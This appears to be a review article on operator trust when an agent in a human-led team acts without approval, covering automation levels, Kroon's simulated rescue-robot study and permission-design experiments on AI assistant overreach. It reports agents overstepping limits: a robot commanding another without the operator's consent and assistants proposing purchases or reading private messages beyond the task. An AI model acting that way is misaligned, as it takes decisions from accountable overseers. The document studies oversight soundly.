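# Trust violation and repair when an agent in a human-led team acts without approval

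## Authority, approval and trust in a team led by a person

A human-agent team has at least one person and at least one agent, who share a goal and whose tasks depend on each other. An agent here is a robot or software system that can choose and carry out actions towards a goal. In many such teams one person, the operator, leads and has the final say over what the agents do. The agents work within agreed authority limits, which separate what an agent may do alone from what needs the operator's approval. Researchers study how the operator's trust changes when an agent acts without the required approval, and what the agent, its designers and the organisation can do afterwards. The issue has come up in experiments with simulated rescue robots and in reports of software agents that exceeded their authority in 2025 and 2026.

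Most of the vocabulary comes from two older fields. Engineers of remotely controlled machines needed to describe how much a machine decides for itself, and organisational psychologists wanted to know what trust between colleagues consists of.

### Teammates and tools

A machine can act without human control, as a thermostat does, without being a team member. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of 76 empirical articles, O'Neill, Schelble and colleagues (2020) set three conditions for counting a machine as a team member. The machine and the people must be interdependent, meaning that they need each other's work and share in the result. The machine must have a degree of agency, meaning that it has some latitude to decide and can start things unprompted. Finally, the people on the team must recognise it as filling a distinct role that would otherwise need a person.

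Under this definition, a route planner that lists three roads when the driver asks is a tool, however heavily the driver relies on it. RoboLeader, a program in a set of military convoy simulations, is a teammate because it keeps the vehicles spaced, proposes a new route when something happens on the road, and makes the change once the person agrees.

Interdependence also changes how people treat a machine. In a 1996 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, which the review describes, people who worked interdependently with a computer saw it as more like themselves, thought its information was better and conformed to it more.

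Some researchers define teaming more strictly. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 scoping review, reserves the term for the most interdependent form of collaboration and also requires social bonding. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to regard AI as a subordinate and not as a true teammate. This is not much of an objection for a team led by a person, since subordinates can be teammates too. It matters more that other people's work depends on the agent and that the agent can act unprompted, because a machine that lacks either is unlikely to overstep its authority in a way that anyone would notice.

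### The ten levels of automation

The usual scale for how much a machine decides comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Sheridan and Verplank studied vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that people controlled from a distance to search for and recover objects on the seabed. Such work was very dangerous for divers, and delay and noise on the line made direct steering clumsy, so there was a case for letting a computer handle short stretches alone under a person's supervision. The scale's ten levels set out how much designers could hand over to the computer. The wording in common use dates from 2000, when Sheridan revised the list with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. O'Neill and colleagues later added the labels in the right-hand column below.

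| Level | What the machine does | Label for human-agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Manual control |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No autonomy |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No autonomy |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No autonomy |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Partial autonomy |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Partial autonomy |
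| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | High autonomy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | High autonomy |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | High autonomy |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | High autonomy |

The steps from 5 to 8 matter most for authority. In an invented example, an inspection team at a chemical plant has an operator in the control room, a technician on the floor, and a wheeled robot with cameras, a gas sensor and an arm. The robot finds a leak and could close a valve.

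At level 5, the robot asks the operator for approval and does nothing until the operator agrees, even if no reply comes. This causes delays, because the robot stands idle whenever the operator is busy or the radio is down.

At level 6, unlike at level 5, silence counts as approval. The robot announces that it will close the valve in thirty seconds and does so unless the operator objects. An operator who is on the telephone for those thirty seconds has, in effect, agreed. O'Neill and colleagues group the two levels together because the person can block the action at both, but the operator's position is much weaker at level 6.

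At level 7, the agent closes the valve and then tells the operator, who can adjust the plan and perhaps reopen the valve but can no longer prevent the closure. At level 8, the agent tells the operator only if asked, and an operator who believes the valve is open has no reason to ask.

The scale can describe an unapproved action compactly. Suppose the team has agreed on level 5 for valves. A robot that closes one without asking and then reports it has acted as if the level were 7, and a robot that doesn't report it has acted as if the level were 8 or higher. The report lets the operator correct the plan, but the action is still unapproved. If the agreed level is 6, the robot oversteps by acting before the thirty seconds are up or after the operator has said no.

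The names designers give these settings can mislead. In the experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant supervised four agents that detected objects and helped identify them on a map, under four settings called manual, advice, consent and veto. Under "consent", the participant confirmed or changed the agent's marking, which is level 5. Under "veto", the agent went ahead and the participant could review and change its decision afterward, which the paper classed as level 7. On the scale itself, a veto is level 6 and stops the action before it happens. The difference is slight for a mark on a map, which the participant can correct, but it may be crucial when the agent operates a valve or sends a message to a customer.

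A single level per machine is also too coarse. The plant robot can rightly be set at level 7 for its own route and level 5 for valves. The 2000 revision already allowed different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes how robotics has recently gone further, with research on which functions belong to the robot, which stay with the person and how the split should change with the task. The review also finds that more autonomy is not uniformly good or bad for a team.

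The scale describes what a machine does but doesn't cover what it has the right to do. Authority is the right to decide on an action, which is different from the ability to carry it out. A robotic arm that can turn one valve can probably turn every valve of that size in the building, but it may not have the authority to turn any of them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The standard definition of trust comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. An operator trusts the robot if they send it out alone on its rounds knowing that a missed leak could injure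 the technician.

The words about monitoring and control exclude much that resembles trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he does not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Similarly, if every valve in the corridor has a mechanical lock, the operator can send the robot in without trusting it with the valves. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people for bringing bad news, nobody takes the risk of bringing it, because they can predict the punishment. A robot that closed the nearest valve at every trace of gas would be equally predictable, but no sensible operator would leave it alone in a plant that needs its valves open.

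Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts. Trustworthiness belongs to the other party, and Mayer and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- Ability is competence in a particular domain. The plant robot reads gauges correctly.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, as that person perceives it. For a machine this comes down to whether the operator believes that its goals serve the team, for instance that it will break off a round to warn the technician of gas.
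- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. The robot asks before it touches a valve, on busy days as well as quiet ones.

These ideas may not apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues were describing trust in a party that people perceive as acting with volition. In *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020) deliberately chose a narrower definition, a person's willingness to rely on a robot to carry out its duties, and for that definition they treat robots as tools. In *Trust repair in human‑agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) stay closer to Mayer's definition, describing human-agent trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and to act on the agent's recommendations and decisions.

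The choice of definition hardly matters if the robot misreads a gauge. It matters more if the robot closes the right valve without asking, because under the thinner definition nothing has gone wrong unless staying within its authority is one of the robot's duties. The simplest remedy is to count staying within its authority as a duty. Integrity then requires only that the operator can judge whether the robot follows the rules, and the robot doesn't need an inner life.

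### Violation, repair and calibration

A trust violation is an event that lowers trust because the agent's conduct fell short of what the operator expected. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, participants headed to a base camp in a video game on the advice of an artificial teammate, which violated their trust through a lapse of ability when it failed to detect an approaching enemy. An unapproved action mainly affects how the operator judges the agent's integrity, and it may improve the operator's view of the agent's ability.

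Trust repair is anything anyone does after a violation to restore trust. It can be verbal, as when the teammate in the game apologized to the participant. It can also be a change of authority, as when the plant's engineers take away the robot's access to valves until they know why it acted.

Repair should aim for calibrated trust, not as much trust as possible. Kox and colleagues call trust calibrated when a person perceives an agent to be as trustworthy as it actually is. An operator with calibrated trust lets a robot read the gauges because it reads them well, but keeps control of the valves because it knows too little about the rest of the plant. If the robot closes a valve without approval, the operator might show undertrust by also rejecting its gauge readings, though nothing is wrong with them, or overtrust by letting it handle all valves from then on because this closure turned out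 fine.

In an emergency experiment by Robinette and colleagues, summarised by Tolmeijer and colleagues, people tended to overtrust a robot even though half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. If a robot will repeat the behaviour it apologised for, an apology that restores the operator's trust makes that trust less well calibrated.

### Failure, surprise and unapproved action

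Three events at the plant can all leave the operator annoyed, and only one of them concerns authority.

An authorised action can fail, as when the robot is allowed to photograph a gauge but its camera breaks down. Tolmeijer and colleagues call this a system failure, because the machine does not do what its makers built it to do. The operator learns something about the robot's ability from the failure.

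An authorised action can also surprise the operator. For example, a robot may leave in the middle of an inspection to charge its battery. It was allowed to do this and worked as designed, but nobody had told the operator to expect it. Tolmeijer and colleagues call this an expectation failure if, in hindsight, the robot should still behave the same way. Giving the operator better information will usually resolve the problem.

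An unapproved action is one that the agent takes without the operator's approval when its authority limits require that approval. Suppose the robot detects solvent vapour and closes the valve on its own. The leak stops, nobody is hurt and the plant loses no product. Although the robot succeeded at the task, it committed a violation. The operator had kept that decision because closing a valve can raise the pressure elsewhere, and the control room has readings from the whole plant, while the robot has them from only one corridor. The pressure happened to stay level this time, but the operator now knows that the robot may also close a valve when the pressure would rise.

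A limit on what the robot may do applies until someone with the right to change it does so, even if the robot breaks it and turns out to be right. The limit may have been wrong, and the team may want to change it, but one good outcome is weak evidence for that because the robot may have been lucky rather than used sound judgement.

The taxonomy by Tolmeijer and colleagues has no separate category for unapproved actions because it sorts events by what the robot's makers intended. If they built the robot to ask for approval and it did not, the closure is a system failure. If they built in an emergency override without telling the operator, the closure is an expectation failure, or a design failure if the override was a bad idea. These distinctions help whoever has to fix the robot, but the operator has the same complaint in each case, that the robot made a decision it had no authority to make.

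The taxonomy scores each type of failure from 1 to 4 for how much it damages trust. A robot that does something unexpected gets a 4, and one that unexpectedly does nothing gets a 2. These scores are the authors' own ratings, not measurements, and they concern surprises in general. They also seem to conflict with a finding by Malle and colleagues, cited in the same paper, that people blame robots more for failing to act than for acting. Blame and trust are different, so the ratings and the finding may both hold, but a robot that waits for approval while the leak spreads may also be blamed.

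### What depends on the operator's lead

An agent that acts first and tells its leader later takes a decision away from the person who had the right to make it and who still has to answer for it. Among equals, the same conduct may be no worse than brusque. If a robot closes a valve without the operator's approval and ruins a batch, the plant manager will want an explanation from the operator. The operator can truthfully say only that the robot did it, and nobody can hold the robot accountable in the operator's place.

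The operator also plans on the assumption that agents will leave reserved decisions alone. After telling the technician that the valve will be open until noon, the operator schedules other work around it and stops thinking about it. Mayer and colleagues observe that trust has to replace supervision in self-directed work teams because managers cannot practically watch everyone. An operator with several agents is in much the same position, and clear limits make the work manageable because the operator need not keep checking the reserved decisions. After an unapproved action, the operator has to check whether the other valves are set as planned. The technician, who heard "open until noon" from the operator, also has reason to wonder whether the operator's statements are reliable.

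## A worked case: a rescue robot that bypassed its leader

The closest experimental test of these ideas is *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis in computer science from Delft University of Technology. Kroon had thirty people lead two simulated rescue robots. A few minutes into the mission, one robot gave the other an order that only the person had the right to give. The first robot then promised to do better, and for half of the participants it also gave up some of its authority. Earlier researchers had mostly tested repair by words, and Kroon expected a promise to work better when backed by a change in behaviour. But average trust kept falling in both groups. It fell further where the robot had given up authority, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

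### The operator and the two robots

Each participant played the operator, a human rescuer in a small city after a disaster. The game showed the city from above as a grid with fourteen buildings. The team had to search the buildings and carry victims to a safe zone, earning three points for each mildly injured victim and six for each critically injured one. The mission ended when all the victims were safe or after thirty minutes.

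Kroon designed the task so that the operator could not ignore the robots. The operator could clear stones from a doorway but needed a robot's help with a rock and could not move a fallen tree at all. It took two rescuers to carry a critically injured victim. Each rescuer could see only two squares in any direction, so the team shared plans and discoveries through a chat window, which had buttons for the operator's standard messages.

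At the start, RescueBot asked the operator to choose the north or the south of the city, then searched the other half by itself. HelperBot was just as strong, but instead of exploring, it followed the operator and carried out instructions. The operator lost a helper whenever HelperBot crossed the map to lift a rock with RescueBot.

The relevant limit on RescueBot's authority in the experiment was that it could request HelperBot's help, but the operator decided whether to send it. Kroon writes that the team agreed on this at the start, but also describes RescueBot as having authority over what HelperBot should assist with, and later defends the design on the ground that RescueBot had a leadership role that included assigning tasks. Participants seem to have learned the limit mainly from the requests and answers in the opening minutes. Someone who thought RescueBot was a deputy leader might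 have seen nothing wrong when it called HelperBot over.

### Agreed control, bypass and repair

For about four minutes, RescueBot asked the operator before it used HelperBot, as arranged. The game paused after two minutes so that the participant could fill in a first trust questionnaire.

About four minutes into the game, when RescueBot next came across a victim or a small obstacle, it announced what it was going to do and ordered HelperBot to come and help. The operator had no way to stop it, and HelperBot obeyed. On the ten-level scale of automation, RescueBot had moved from level 5, where it waits for approval, to level 7, where it acts and informs the person. The game then paused for a second questionnaire.

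Kroon deliberately had RescueBot break the limit for a good purpose, to get on with the rescue, so that participants' moral views about harm would not affect the result. This makes the case a pure example of an unapproved action, but a mild one, because the operator lost a helper only briefly and nobody in the game was harmed as a result.

The repair came as soon as the game resumed. All participants received a promise to do better, though Kroon does not give its exact wording. For fifteen of them, RescueBot otherwise behaved as it had before the bypass. For the other fifteen, it also dropped to a lower level of autonomy, and a new button appeared on the screen. The operator could press "Disallow" to stop RescueBot from requesting HelperBot for joint work, and "Allow" to lift the ban. Participants then played to the end of the mission and filled in a final questionnaire.

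RescueBot's messages carried most of the difference between high and low autonomy:

| What RescueBot finds | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Stones | Says it will remove them; the operator chooses alone or together | Recommends removal; the operator chooses alone, together or move on |
| Rock | Highly recommends removal with HelperBot; the operator chooses remove or move on | Recommends removal; the operator chooses remove or move on |
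| Fallen tree | Says it will remove it; the operator has no choice | Recommends removal; the operator chooses remove or move on |
| Mildly injured victim | Says it will rescue the victim; the operator chooses alone or together | Recommends rescue; the operator chooses alone, together or move on |
| Critically injured victim | Highly recommends rescue with HelperBot; the operator chooses rescue or move on | Recommends rescue; the operator chooses rescue or move on |

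The change was smaller than the labels suggest. For rocks and critically injured victims, the operator had the same two choices at both levels, and only the wording softened. For stones and mildly injured victims, the operator gained the option of moving on. The operator went from no say to the final say only for fallen trees, which RescueBot could remove without HelperBot anyway.

The new messages therefore gave the operator more control over whether RescueBot did a job at all, whereas the bypass had been about who commanded HelperBot. The button addressed the bypass directly, but six of the fifteen participants never pressed it. Of the other nine, five had lifted their ban by the end, having pressed "Allow" as often as "Disallow". Only four participants finished the mission with RescueBot barred from using HelperBot.

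Participants may have had practical reasons for lifting a ban. During a ban, RescueBot could not get help from HelperBot, so they had to walk over and help it themselves. A participant who pressed "Allow" may have trusted RescueBot again, or may have wanted to avoid those trips.

### Trust kept falling after the repair

The questionnaire was a fourteen-item version of a standard scale for trust in robots. Participants estimated what percentage of the time RescueBot would be dependable, have errors, follow directions and so on, and the average gave a score out of 100. The table shows the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets to show how widely participants differed.

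| When participants answered | Promise only | Promise plus authority change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bypass | 66.3 (14.6) | 63.8 (10.9) |
| After the bypass, before the repair | 60.2 (14.0) | 61.7 (12.7) |
| At the end of the mission | 58.8 (15.5) | 55.1 (12.8) |

Kroon first ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than expected from the scatter in the scores. Trust changed significantly over time (F(2,54) = 6.351, p < 0.01). The time of measurement accounted for about a fifth of the variation within individual participants' scores (partial eta squared = 0.190). Kroon found no significant difference between the two groups overall and no sign that trust changed differently in each. Kroon reports no test of the separate steps, so it is unclear whether the drop after the bypass was significant by itself.

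To compare the repairs, Kroon subtracted each participant's score after the bypass from their score at the end. A successful repair should give a positive number. The average change was -1.4 for the promise alone and -5.9 for the promise with the authority change. The changes in the authority-change group were far from normally distributed, so Kroon used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks. The difference between the groups was not significant (H = 2.1085, p = 0.1465).

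Trust fell about as much after the repair as after the bypass. Averaged over both groups, the score dropped by 4.2 points from the first questionnaire to the second and by another 4.0 from the second to the last. On these figures, neither repair restored any trust. However, the period before the last questionnaire was the longest, and much happened in it besides the repair.

The difference in when the two groups lost trust does not show that giving up authority made matters worse. The promise-only group lost 6.2 points around the bypass and little afterwards, while the authority-change group lost 2.1 points around the bypass and more later. Both groups had played exactly the same game up to the second questionnaire, so the gap of 4.1 points between their early losses can only be chance. The gap between their later changes, after different repairs, was only slightly larger, at 4.5 points on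 Kroon's figures. Over the whole mission the two groups lost similar amounts, 7.6 and 8.8 points.

### What the experiment could not separate

Kroon compared two repairs but had no control group without a repair, so nobody can tell from the study whether the promise helped. Trust might have fallen much further if RescueBot had said nothing, or it might have ended up at the same level.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such a group in an experiment with 38 people who played a firefighting game alongside a robot. Halfway through, the robot declined to come and help because it was leading a bystander out of the building. It told half of the players only that it was busy and gave the others the reason. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust fell from about 8 to 4.3 without the reason and 4.7 with it. By the end, it had risen to 6.2 among players who never got a reason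 and 7.9 among those who did. Some trust came back because the robot returned after thirty seconds and kept working, so only the difference between the groups is evidence that the explanation helped. Refusing to help is a different offence from taking over someone else's helper, but the same reasoning applies to Kroon's promise.

Kroon also had no comparison group that played without a bypass, so the fall in trust between the first two questionnaires may be due to RescueBot's disobedience or to two more minutes in a confusing game. Kroon suspects that early confusion lowered trust by itself. But Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Alhaji and colleagues in which trust in an industrial robot rose gradually as long as it made no mistakes. If trust would also have risen in Kroon's game without the bypass, the bypass reduced trust by more than the measured fall.

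A more basic problem was that the software slowed down during each mission. Each step of the simulation took about a tenth of a second at the start and over a second by the end, which slowed the whole game, and participants in both groups complained that the robots were slow. They completed the final questionnaire, the only one after the repair, when the lag was at its worst. They rated how often RescueBot would be unresponsive, function successfully and meet the needs of the mission, and the lag could reasonably have made their answers less favourable on all three. Webb and colleagues excluded online players whose game ran below fifteen frames a second. Frames and simulation steps are not quite the same, but a game that takes a second to respond would hardly have met that standard.

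The slowdown may have biased the comparison by affecting the authority-change group more, rather than lowering both groups' final scores equally. At low autonomy, RescueBot stopped to ask more often, for instance at every fallen tree, and every question could lengthen the mission. Longer missions would have exposed the authority-change group to more of the lag. Kroon does not report how long the missions lasted in each group, so this remains possible.

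### Whether participants noticed the bypass

Trust repair presupposes a violation that the operator noticed. One participant in the promise-only group wrote that the robots had "acted and performed 100% on my decisions", which was untrue because RescueBot had overruled every participant once. Kroon reads the answer as acceptance of the bypass, but the participant may just as well not have noticed the bypass.

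Participants could easily have missed the bypass, because RescueBot announced it in the same chat window as dozens of routine reports. Several said they couldn't keep up with the chat, and one had to scroll back to find out which rooms the robots had searched. These participants could also have overlooked the promise, or the change from "I will" to "I recommend" that was meant to show RescueBot's new modesty. Kroon had run a small pilot to check that people could tell the two versions apart, but does not report asking participants in the main experiment whether they had noticed the bypass or the repair.

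An earlier experiment from the same university suggests that the bypass made a weak impression. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues used the same software, a similar rescue mission and a robot also called RescueBot. The robot gave each of the 80 participants a wrong weather forecast, apologised and explained its mistake, and later gave a correct forecast. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 0.56 to 1.13 points, depending on how much the person and the robot relied on each other, and afterwards rose by 0.33 to 0.72.

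Those falls cover 14 to 28 per cent of the length of the scale, whereas the trust of Kroon's participants changed by only 2 and 6 per cent after the bypass. So trust can visibly drop and recover in this kind of game, even with only three questionnaires. However, the wrong forecast did obvious harm, because participants who followed it were caught in heavy rain, lost ten points and could not move until it stopped. RescueBot's bypass sometimes did the operator no harm that they would have noticed.

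The questionnaire may also have been a poor match for this violation. Kroon designed the bypass as a breach of integrity, but most of the fourteen items concern reliability and performance. Only two, about performing exactly as instructed and following directions, come close to covering authority. If a participant lowered RescueBot's rating by 30 points on both and left the rest unchanged, the overall score would fall by just over 4 points, about the average drop Kroon found.

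### Thirty participants and a null result

A non-significant result from a small experiment does not show that two treatments work equally well. With fifteen people in each group, a standard test would detect a moderate difference (half a standard deviation) only about one time in four. Kroon would have needed about 64 people in each group to detect it four times out of five.

A rough calculation from the means and standard deviations gives a 95 per cent range for the true difference, from about 13 points in favour of the promise alone to about 4 points in favour of adding the authority change. A large benefit from this particular authority change, in this particular game, therefore looks unlikely, but a small benefit, no effect and real harm all remain possible. The range is shaky because it assumes roughly normal scores, and the changes in the authority-change group were badly skewed. One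 or two participants with very large losses could have pulled that group's average down, and Kroon does not report medians.

The authority change also combined a longer promise, more questions from RescueBot and a new button. Kroon suggests that the button may have kept reminding people of the violation. If so, a less noticeable reduction in authority might have worked better, but the study design can't separate the effects of the three parts.

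All thirty participants came from Kroon's social network, and 26 were between 25 and 34. On a leadership questionnaire, they all scored highest on the democratic style (one scored equally high on the hands-off style), and none scored highest on the authoritarian style. People who like to share decisions may mind less when a robot makes one for them. An incident commander who is responsible for the outcome could react differently.

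### Figures and conclusions that do not agree

Kroon's thesis reports an average change of -5.914 after the repair in the authority-change group, but the means in the same table give -6.617 (55.092 minus 61.709). For the promise-only group, the reported change matches the difference between the means exactly.

The analysis of variance has a similar problem. With two groups and three measurements, the second number in the brackets after F should be twice the number of participants minus four. Thirty participants would give 56, but Kroon reports 54, which implies 29 participants.

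A single missing questionnaire would explain both discrepancies. If one person in the authority-change group had no final score, Kroon would have averaged the second score over fifteen people and the change over only fourteen. That person's second score would then have been about 71.6, which is plausible. Kroon does not mention a missing questionnaire, so this is a guess. It would not alter the main result, since both versions of the figure show a loss of trust.

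The method chapter also describes the trust items as seven-point scales, while the questionnaire in the appendix uses percentages. The percentages must be right, because an average of 60 is impossible on a seven-point scale. Kroon defines a measure of how willingly participants sent HelperBot when RescueBot asked for it, but never reports the results, which would have shown whether participants acted on their distrust.

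A more serious problem is that the data don't support the explanation in the concluding chapter. Kroon writes there that the authority change harmed the recovery of trust by adding to participants' task load, which was already somewhat above average. The idea is reasonable, since RescueBot asked more questions and the operator had an extra button to think about. But on a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their load at 5.1 on average with the promise alone and 5.6 with the authority change, a difference well within chance (p = 0.43).

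The correlation between load and trust in the authority-change group is also evidence against this explanation. Participants who reported a higher load tended to have a better change in trust after the repair (rho = 0.564, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order), whereas the correlation should have been negative if load had damaged recovery. In the promise-only group it was negative but not significant (rho = -0.317). The abstract in the university's online repository, where Kroon mentions a positive correlation, fits the data better than the concluding chapter does.

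The positive correlation needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Kroon measured load only once, at the end, in fifteen people per group, and tested several correlations. Participants also kept asking whether the item on physical demand meant their own effort with mouse and keyboard or the on-screen rescuer's, and that item made up a sixth of the load score. If the correlation does hold, it may be because RescueBot consulted the busiest operators most and they liked being consulted.

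### What the participants wrote

After the final questionnaire, Kroon asked participants in writing how they had experienced the team's power dynamic and what advice they had for the robots. Their answers are more useful than the scores for understanding the bypass.

Some participants welcomed RescueBot's initiative. One in the authority-change group called the robots' independence "very good" and said it had made the mission manageable. Another, in the promise-only group, thought the robot had been more productive and efficient than they were. Most participants were new to the game and had a lot to keep track of, so a robot that made some decisions for them could be a relief. This complicates the experiment, because there is little lost trust to repair when the operator is pleased with the bypass.

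Another participant in the authority-change group didn't think a leader needed full control as long as the robots kept reporting what they were doing. But early in the mission, RescueBot requested HelperBot just as this participant needed it, and they wanted to keep it. They suggested that RescueBot check whether someone was about to use HelperBot before calling it away to remove an object. Their objection was to RescueBot's bad timing, which came from not knowing what the operator was about to do. A promise to ask next time addresses that problem, because the operator has the missing information, while softer wording about fallen trees doesn't.

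A participant in the promise-only group suggested instead that HelperBot stay with the operator while a second pair of robots worked independently. RescueBot would then have its own helper and no reason to take the operator's. Kroon treats this as a suggestion about team size, but it would also remove the conflict over authority.

Other participants were less comfortable. One in the promise-only group felt that "control could be taken from me at any time". Kroon writes in the concluding chapter that some participants felt betrayed, but none of the answers printed in the thesis is that strong.

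The participant who feared losing control gave a reason that had little to do with the bypass. They wrote that the robot could stop asking questions, or that they might hear nothing for a long time. Kroon examined such silences in the game's records and found that a participant had probably overlooked a question in the chat or pressed a "Remove" button when the robot was waiting for a "Rescue" command. The robot then stood still until it got a valid answer. It was deferring to the operator, but nothing on the screen made that clear, so at least one operator took the silence as a sign that they were losing control.

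## Deciding in advance what the agent may do without approval

An operator can say that an agent broke a limit only if they shared an understanding of that limit. In Kroon's rescue game, the limit was vague enough that some participants may have missed it. People who delegate work to software agents often leave the limit just as vague, giving an instruction and assuming that the agent will recognize what it doesn't allow.

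Even careful readers disagree about what an instruction permits. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, wrote 156 short scenarios about office and household tasks and asked three computer-science students what the agent should do in each. Twelve pairs of scenarios involved the same action, but the user requested that action in one scenario and something narrower in the other. In one pair, for example, the action was moving a meeting, and the user told the agent either to move it or to look for conflicts in tomorrow's calendar and report back. The share of votes for acting fell from 81 per cent when the user requested the action to 53 per cent when the request was narrower, but the majority still favoured acting in eight of the twelve narrower cases. The panel was small, but an operator and a designer who differed this much would also disagree about whether a violation had happened.

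A usable limit names the action, the person who decides whether to take it, and any exceptions. "Close no valve without my approval" does this, while "be careful with the valves" leaves the decision to the robot.

### Four ways to divide the decisions

The strictest arrangement applies level 5 of the ten-level scale to every action, so the agent always needs the operator's approval before it acts. The operator sees each action before it happens but has to answer every request.

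Under automated review, a second program, usually a language model, checks each proposed action and passes only the doubtful ones to the operator. This reduces interruptions, but the operator may not know how the program decides which actions are doubtful.

With standing rules, the operator decides in advance how to treat each kind of action, usually as "allow", "ask" or "never". Most of the effort comes before work begins, when the operator knows least about the cases the rules will cover.

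At level 6, the agent acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. Operators have to respond only if they object, but they have to be watching during the countdown.

Any arrangement that produces many requests may lead to approval fatigue, in which people give each request less attention as more arrive. An operator who has approved forty harmless actions in a morning may approve the forty-first without reading it.

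### An experiment on permission designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the first three arrangements in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

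One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and sent participants the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

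| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection against overreach, although Yan had expected them to give people stronger control. After Yan adjusted for differences between the actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which let through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person. Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after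 correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete nearly all the required actions, so the groups that blocked more overreach had not done so by refusing everything.

The rules were weak because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" in all four categories. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group, and the "ask" rules turned 199 of them into requests. Participants approved 133 of these requests, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went through. The other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

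Choosing "ask" was reasonable for a category such as spending, which covered both the ride to the airport that the participant needed and the lounge pass that nobody had requested. "Never" would have blocked both. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing the participant needed, because both attempts to read it were overreach. Still, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for this category, and they couldn't have known when they set the rule that both attempts would be overreach.

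Yan randomly assigned the first participants to groups but later recruited 19 people for the standing-rules group alone, to bring its size closer to the others. This later recruitment does not seem to explain the result, because the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, in the randomly assigned sample. A more serious limitation is that the money, messages and files were imaginary, and people might guard their own bank records more closely.

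### What an approval proves

None of the assistant's actions in those 133 cases counts as unapproved, because it asked and the participant agreed. An organisation that checked its logs would find approval for every action, even though the assistant had bought, read or published things outside the task.

Some of these approvals probably reflected what people wanted. All 31 participants whose rules caused the assistant to ask let it call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the standing-rules group still approved 61 per cent of overreach requests, compared with 32 per cent among people asked to approve each action.

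It is unclear why people who had written rules approved so much more. Selection could explain part of the difference, because participants who had chosen "never" received no requests in that category, leaving the more permissive participants to answer. But it cannot explain all of it. Even if every overreach action that a rule settled automatically is counted as a refusal, the group approved 133 of 245, or 54 per cent, a higher rate than either other group. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt they had already done the part that needed care, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

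Approval fatigue is not a good explanation for this difference either, because the people who answered the most requests approved the smallest share of overreach. But the whole session took about eleven minutes, and Yan mentions fatigue only as a risk of longer use and did not measure it. The results could be different over a shift of several hours or a month with the same agent.

An approval shows that the agent had the right to act. It is much weaker evidence that the operator understood the action, noticed that it went beyond the task or would have thought to request it. If the lounge pass was a mistake, the operator shares responsibility for it, but the designers still have to explain why the agent proposed it. A high approval rate is also a poor measure of trust, since people may also approve because they like the action or want to get on with their day.

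Operators' sense of control is no better as evidence. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, and their ratings did not differ reliably between designs, although one design allowed far more overreach.

The form of a request also affects whether the agent acts after receiving approval. When the models in Pochampally's tests stopped to ask a question, they always received the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." After a simple request for permission, the model acted in 117 of 120 cases. When the question also asked for information, it acted in only three-quarters of cases, because a plain yes did not answer the whole question. A request that covers one action and states which part of the task the action serves gives the operator something definite to approve.

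### How often agents overstep when only words limit them

All these designs assume that something makes the agent stop before it acts. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what language-model agents do when only the instruction restrains them. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, is a fixed set of 286 tasks.

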